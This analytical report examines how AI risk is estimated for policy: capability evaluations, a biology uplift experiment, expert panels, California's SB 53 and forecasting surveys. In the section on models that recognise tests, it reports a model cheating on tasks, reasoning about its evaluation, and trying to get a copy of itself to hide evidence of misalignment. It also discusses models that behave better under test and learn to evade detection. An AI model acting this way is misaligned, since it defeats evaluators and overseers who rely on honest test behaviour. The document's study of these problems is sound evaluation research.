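A week after the release, by contrast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never ran code of its choice on a target, while the best models did so in about 20. The two results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and still be much weaker at hacking.

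CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, after officials had told it to pause its public reports. The pause evidently had exceptions. If the government publishes its tests of foreign models but keeps its tests of American ones secret, readers can learn only the foreign models' weaknesses, even if every published number is accurate.

#### Who would use which number

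Opponents of strict American rules can cite a two-month gap between American and Chinese AI to argue that a short delay for testing would let China take the lead. Critics of export controls on computer chips can cite the same gap as evidence that the controls have failed, although supporters might answer that the controls need to be tighter. People who want to keep the controls as they are can cite an eight-month gap, as can people who think American companies have time to spend longer on safety.

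UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in computer security, which is a reason to strengthen defences quickly. The institute describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The estimate could also support limits on releasing the most capable open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. It doesn't cover biology or the economy, but Semafor reported it under a headline about AI models in general, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

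An official could avoid most of this confusion by asking for the gap in the abilities that a particular policy covers. A mathematics score, for example, is of little use to someone writing rules on hacking tools. There may be no single correct way to weight different abilities when arguing about which country is ahead overall, and more testing won't provide one.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

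All these estimates concern what a model can do in a test, but a regulator usually wants to know how much more harm people could do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes one of the few experiments that come close to measuring this. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

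About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (four people) completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (five people). The difference was not statistically significant, and a fair headline could be that AI hadn't helped novices to finish.

Too few people finished the experiment to conclude that AI doesn't help. A rough 95 per cent interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a cut of almost four fifths to a near tripling. If AI had doubled the rate, an experiment of this size would have detected the effect only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would have required about 640 participants.

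The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the data, so it is more useful for designing the next experiment than for settling the question.

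Developers had already been more cautious about models from the same period. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

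The experiment doesn't show that these classifications were wrong, because both companies acted on a possibility that it didn't rule out. Rudner's argument about the consequences of errors applies here, since leaving out a needed safeguard might contribute to an epidemic, which is worse than annoying some scientists with an unnecessary one.

It does weaken the evidence from written trials, on which the classifications partly rely. In Anthropic's own trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Writing a plan doesn't require steady hands or the experience to notice that a cell culture has gone bad, so a large advantage in planning may shrink in the laboratory. Written trials are quicker and cheaper, but a regulator shouldn't read their results as an increase in the number of people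 who could make a weapon.

The age of the models is a harder problem. The experiment ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out. A larger experiment would be more precise but would probably take longer, so its models would be even older when the results appeared. A company could cite the null result to defend a model that nobody in the experiment used, and a critic could dismiss the result because it didn't cover that model. Researchers could reduce the delay by repeating a shorter set of tasks with each generation of models, which would at least show whether AI's help is growing.

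### Models that recognise a test

The biology experiment measured what people achieved, so the models could do little to distort the result. Most evaluations test the model itself, which, as Rost warned, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its evaluation environment.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of real tasks. It recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests and follows the rules in all of them, but breaks the rules at its usual rate in the rest. Evaluators would see it break the rules in only 2 per cent of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 2 per cent instead of 10.

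Training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, so a model could behave better in tests than in use without having a hidden plan. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, so before correcting a score, evaluators need evidence that the model both recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, including one attempt to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and the company had told METR about the incidents. METR found this reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

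Behaviour in tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that is careful to hide its misbehaviour. A sceptic could therefore object that METR is reassured by bad behaviour and alarmed by good behaviour. Evaluators could look for other evidence by comparing tests with records of the model's ordinary work, or by checking whether training had rewarded it for concealing its reasoning. METR says this takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide.

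### Declaring the assumptions

To address weaknesses like these, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development, even if no test had found a danger.

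For an existing model, the assumptions include that the evaluation covers all possible harms, that the stand-in task is valid, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. METR's usual rule on cheating makes the last assumption doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that takes a shortcut on a long task doesn't show whether it could have finished the task properly.

Developers also make assumptions about models they haven't built yet. They often plan to watch for a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and to stop when they see it. This works only if the milder ability comes first and leaves them enough time to react. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently predict how large the gap between the two abilities will be, or whether there will be one.

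They see no way at present to justify several of the assumptions about a model acting on its own, so their rule, taken literally, would stop much of today's frontier development. People who think the danger is great enough will see that as the point of the rule, while others will see a ban presented as a reporting requirement. A legislator should decide openly whether the law is meant to stop development or only to require reporting.

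Disclosing assumptions would be useful even without the power to stop development. METR published all three of its time horizons, so a reader who disagrees with how cheating is handled in one can use another. Opponents may attack the listed assumptions, as they attacked the EPA's, but they would find it harder to claim that an evaluator had hidden a convenient choice.

Justifying an assumption is harder than declaring it, and how hard depends on the problem. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people know what to do but don't do it. For the second kind, evaluators could run the network test 40 times instead of ten and decide how to count cheating before testing starts. Unpublished tests would also help, as long as evaluators replace them when the questions leak. Research is still needed on models' ability to recognize tests and on how to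 predict the harm people will do with a model from its abilities.

Legislators can't wait for all of that research, so the law also needs a rule for estimates that depend on the method. If a duty began at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's usual way of counting and above it under the other two. Legislators could rely on the usual estimate alone, or apply the duty whenever any reasonable method puts a model above the threshold. The second rule would restrict a larger number of harmless models, but a developer would no longer gain by arguing for the most favourable count.

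## Expert panels and surveys of expert opinion

A test can give very different answers depending on how someone counts the results, so a legislator may prefer to ask many experts. Members of an expert panel argue over the evidence and publish a text they can all accept, while in a survey each expert gives a number and the researchers report the median and the spread. Regulators have used panels more than surveys, mainly for advice on what AI companies should disclose and who should check them. Surveys provide the probabilities of disaster that panels tend to avoid, but experts' answers differ so much that a politician can find one to support almost any policy.

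### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, world leaders asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chairs the resulting series of reports. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

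More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who commented on drafts of the AI report. The writers had full discretion over the text and took up the comments they thought appropriate. Governments have far more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. A government can't tone down the AI report's findings about its own companies, but it hasn't agreed to the findings either, so it can ignore them without contradicting itself.

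The British government is closer to the project than any other. UK AISI staff serve in the secretariat with staff from Bengio's institute in Quebec, and the British Crown owns the copyright. UK AISI therefore helps run a review of a field in which it is a leading tester. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The United States backed the report's first edition but withheld its support from the second, while China nominated an expert. Many American academics still worked on the report, so it probably lost little expertise. It may lose more influence in Washington, where officials can now dismiss it as other countries' work.

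The writers handle disagreement mostly by describing a range of possibilities. They call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Experts with opposite expectations can accept that sentence, but it does little to help officials choose which future to prepare for. In the second edition, the writers try to be more specific by using scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit.

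People can agree on the wording of a risk estimate while disagreeing widely about the probability it describes. In 1951, American intelligence officials warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all approved the same words.

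Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench useless rules, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Rudner's point about the consequences of error, but Bengio and colleagues leave governments to decide which error is worse. They did make a value judgement about the scope of the second edition, which concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm.

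A large panel is also slow. The second edition reports that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That same month, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If agents improve at that rate, a figure like the half-hour one will be almost six times too low after a year. Bengio's team has published updates between editions, which helps, but this process is better suited to explaining a type of risk than to judging a model that a company plans to release next week.

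### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research without prescribing policy. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call for applications, and the assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

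According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel's members come from every region and serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company. A fixed term doesn't guarantee independence, but no single government can dismiss them the way the American health secretary dismissed his vaccine advisers. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

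The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel covered seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. A fuller report is due in 2027.

The UN panel's most useful finding for regulators is that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The panel described the institutions needed for independent risk assessment as "embryonic", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, and called for stronger independent evaluation. It hasn't tested models itself or estimated how dangerous a particular one is. A government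 without a testing institute gets a trustworthy summary from the panel, but would still need test results from elsewhere to decide whether to restrict a model.

The panel also has no regulator to alert, unlike the EU's scientific panel, which can alert the European Commission. It can only publish and hope that governments respond. Nearly 30 countries later backed a statement calling for independent evaluation, which is consistent with the panel's advice, but the summer's attacks by AI agents are at least as likely to explain their support.

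In September, the head of the UN panel signed the open letter asking companies to use evaluators with full editorial control, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A government that already objects to the panel can now say that the panel's leadership takes sides in a policy dispute, even though scientists are entitled to campaign for better evidence.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

An expert panel's advice can be traced into the text of a California law. The law's history begins with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

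Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also argued that it would curtail innovation, according to CalMatters. At the same time, he asked three academics to advise him on workable rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

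Newsom's choice of advisers may have affected the advice, just as the FDA can influence a committee by choosing its temporary members. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. But the group's draft had reviewers from both sides, including Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had supported the bill, and the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, collected comments and released the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out eight principles and takes no position on any particular bill. The group did not try to settle how dangerous AI is. It wrote, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks," but argued that California needed rules anyway.

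Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommended ways to get better information. If companies publish their safety practices and report accidents, officials learn something whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The group also accepted a broad range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other industries, because the science of testing AI was still immature.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after his veto. The table compares the group's advice with the law.

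| The group's advice | What SB 53 does | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish information about safety | Requires published safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Close |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees; a July 2025 draft also covered contractors | Fairly close |
| Set up reporting of harmful events | Requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Close, though the reports are confidential |
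| Encourage outside evaluation and protect evaluators from legal action | Makes companies disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require any or protect them | Weak |
| Make thresholds easy to update | Asks a state department for yearly recommendations to the legislature | Weak |

The timing suggests that the group influenced the law. Early in 2025, Wiener's bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure and incident-reporting rules in July, a few weeks after the group's final report. The Governor of California (2026) says the group's recommendations were part of why he signed the bill. The whistleblower rules can't be evidence of the group's influence, because they were in the bill before the group published anything.

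The table also shows that companies gained from the changes to the experts' advice. Lawmakers kept the parts that require companies to describe their own work and weakened the parts that would have given outsiders more power over it. The July draft, for example, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer without new legislation.

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size had little effect on the new law, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill he had vetoed. Bommasani and colleagues had called such thresholds imperfect but necessary, which gave him an expert reason to accept one. Perhaps more important, SB 53 requires far less of the companies above the threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold does less damage.

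### California asks experts again

A year later Newsom wanted stronger rules. On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he gave the state's Government Operations Agency two months to consult national experts and recommend changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists ideas he wanted considered, including stationing an IVO inside each frontier company, having IVOs check companies' safety documents, building a way to shut models down, and counting losses of control as critical incidents.

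The four experts were Gillian Hadfield, whose idea of regulatory markets is the basis for IVOs; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wrote the report after consulting the experts and the state's emergency office, though news reports often call it the panel's recommendations. Without a separate statement from the experts, outsiders can't tell where the agency departed from their advice.

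The report moved authority over standards away from private evaluators. Newsom's order had suggested that companies' documents should meet standards an IVO considered adequate. The report proposes that the state set the standards. Licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The IVOs would still have considerable influence, because writing a test procedure involves decisions such as how to count a model that cheats or refuses to answer.

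The shutdown power would be the most direct link yet between a risk estimate and a regulatory decision. State officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it.

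"Compelling evidence" is a much higher standard than "cannot rule out", the standard OpenAI used when it restricted its own work on Astra. This makes sense for a sudden shutdown, which could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. But it also means the power would be of little use against a danger that nobody has managed to measure.

Other recommendations would fill gaps in SB 53. CalMatters reports that the state would protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, and would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had already included regular outside checks and the ability to shut down a model. His office says he is acting now because of the recent incidents, and CalMatters notes that he is widely expected to run for president. Experts had been recommending outside evaluation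 since at least 2025, so events and politics probably did more than new advice to change his position.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on the legislation the recommendations need, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, expects the main threat to come from the courts because he thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). SB 53's history suggests that lawmakers could also weaken the plan by keeping the duties to report and dropping the duties to give outsiders access.

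### The president's advisers

The White House told the Associated Press that President Trump had also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). His new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from early October to write a separate report on risks and the government's responsibilities.

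David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the science council, also takes part in the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials have said the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has stressed the danger of falling behind foreign adversaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described AI leaders' warnings about threats to humanity's survival as alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

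Officials have announced much of the decision before the assessment, reversing the order the Red Book recommends. The advisers might still produce a careful assessment, but they know which answer would be convenient, so an unwelcome finding from them would be more persuasive than a reassuring one.

### The same experts on several panels

These panels provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests because some people worked on more than one of them. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel, reviewed California's 2025 draft and led one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice. Nelson advised on both the international report and California's 2026 recommendations. Hadfield reviewed California's 2025 report and advised on the 2026 recommendations. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of California's 2025 report and worked on the international one.

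Some of them also help governments carry out their advice. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi, Cuéllar and others wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and Cuéllar had both worked on the report that preceded the law.

Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts this sort of network, which helps explain why officials in different places hear similar advice. Agreement between two panels is therefore weak confirmation, since some of the same people may have written both texts. The network also includes critics. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a senior adviser to the international report, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers. Both are among the best-known opponents of basing policy on experts' estimates of the probability of extinction.

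### The tournament of 2022

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute strongly influenced the dispute over those probabilities. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology or other threats. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events over a few months or years.

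Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid participants for persuasive explanations and, where they could check the outcome, for accurate forecasts.

They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. These are the median estimates for AI by 2100.

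| Event caused by AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument barely reduced the difference between the specialists and the superforecasters. The specialists thought the superforecasters didn't understand how quickly AI could improve, while the superforecasters thought the specialists had spent too long among people who shared their fears. The superforecasters' criticism had some merit, because many of the specialists had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritized preventing extinction.

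By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Bengio and colleagues list gold-medal performance among the developments of 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But participants who did well on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so their records couldn't settle the larger dispute.

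The institute also brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, for about two months in 2023. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the first group and about 0.1 per cent in the second. The groups looked for evidence that could emerge by 2030 and bring their estimates closer. The best candidate was an evaluator finding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected even this to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

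That result is discouraging for any evaluators who hope better tests will bring critics and supporters of strict rules together. Most of the disagreement in this experiment was about what happens later, including how fast AI would develop and how well people would respond.

### Asking thousands of researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran a far larger survey in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. In one question, it asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent.

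Rewording the question to specify that people had lost control of AI doubled the median to 10 per cent, even though the outcome was the same. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

A similar problem affected predictions of when AI would overtake people. The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

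The choice of average can also change the decision. The regulator in the earlier example should restrict a model once the probability of danger passes 10 per cent. If that regulator used the survey to decide about AI as a whole, it would impose restrictions based on the mean of 16 per cent but not the median of 5 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Statisticians can't say which average is correct without knowing whether that minority is better informed.

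The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to make such surveys more useful by repeatedly questioning a standing panel of more than 300 experts about AI, often about things it can check within a few years. In the first results, from late 2025, experts on average gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, including AI that can do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a helpful assistant. Repeating the questions should show which experts are accurate and how quickly they change their minds, though it still won't produce a track record on extinction.

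### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They said that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's guess is not such a reason. They considered three possible sources for a probability. Insurers use the frequency of past events, but there is no past case of AI causing the extinction of a species like ours. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third source is personal judgement, which they described as feelings with numbers attached.

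They also doubted that good forecasters can be trusted on rare events, because ordinary scoring barely punishes someone who overestimates a tiny risk. The tournament's figures show how serious this is. Suppose the century ends without AI causing extinction. An observer who began with equal confidence in the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent could update by comparing how likely each group thought that outcome was:

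(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

If AI caused human extinction, no one could score the forecasts. After a century without extinction, the superforecasters' estimate would look only 1.03 times as credible as the specialists', and it would take about 112 such centuries for the evidence to favour theirs by 20 to one.

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that believes a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, but leaves AI unrestricted, is acting as if the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. Writing the number down lets critics challenge it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who reject numbers still use words such as "unlikely", and Kent's colleagues show how much disagreement such words can conceal.

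The reply shows that officials should state what probability their policy depends on, but not that they should take that probability from a survey. At a cut-off of 1 per cent, the specialists in the tournament would favour restrictions and the superforecasters would oppose them, and there is no good way to choose between the groups. Some policies don't require that choice. If a rule costs a thousandth of what the disaster would, and would prevent it, the rule is worth having at any probability above 0.1 per cent, and both groups' medians were higher than that.

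This helps to explain why California could legislate while its experts disagreed. Publishing a safety framework is cheap for a large company, so legislators didn't need to know whether the risk was 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent. That question will be harder to avoid if they limit how much computing power a company may use to automate AI research, because the limit could cost the company a lot of money and deprive other people of the benefits of the research.

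Experts' personal estimates influence politics. In November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, in calling for action on AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* added that Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The number looks precise, and the article does not mention that it is several times higher than the median answer in a survey of his field.

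Narrower surveys are easier to defend. The 14 experts OpenAI consulted about its biology thresholds judged particular tasks they knew well, and later research can show whether people who use models above such a threshold do better in a laboratory. Asking about specific, testable tasks may be the best use of expert surveys in regulation, although OpenAI's sample was small and the company chose the experts itself.

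### Whom the public wants to set the rules

Supporters of independent evaluation often cite opinion polls. Kalkar and colleagues collect several of them, and Jefferson Public Radio reports another from California.

| Poll | Who ran it | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Fathom, which promotes IVOs | Having "independent subject matter experts" develop AI guardrails | 56% |
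| United States, 2025 | Fathom | The view that IVOs are "an important first step" | 70% |
| United States, 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Compulsory "independent safety standards", even if AI develops more slowly | 86% |
| California, 2026 | Carnegie Endowment | Government-required testing of advanced models | About 75% |

Fathom's results need the most caution, because it drafted model legislation for the scheme it asked about. Most people had probably never heard of an IVO before the questionnaire described one. The Carnegie Endowment isn't neutral either, since its president co-led the California report that recommended outside evaluation. But Quinnipiac found even stronger support despite mentioning a cost in its question, so Fathom's sponsorship can't explain the overall pattern.

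The polls show much more agreement about whether to have rules than about who should write them. Only a little over half of Fathom's respondents chose independent experts. The public may also support testing without sharing specialists' fears. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited.

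"Independent" may also mean something different to respondents than it does in law. Under SB 813, the state can recognise an organisation as independent even if the company it checks chose and paid it. People might trust such an evaluator less, just as doctors in a study by Kesselheim and colleagues had less trust in company-funded trials. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that developers pay the evaluators and the other half that a public fund pays them.
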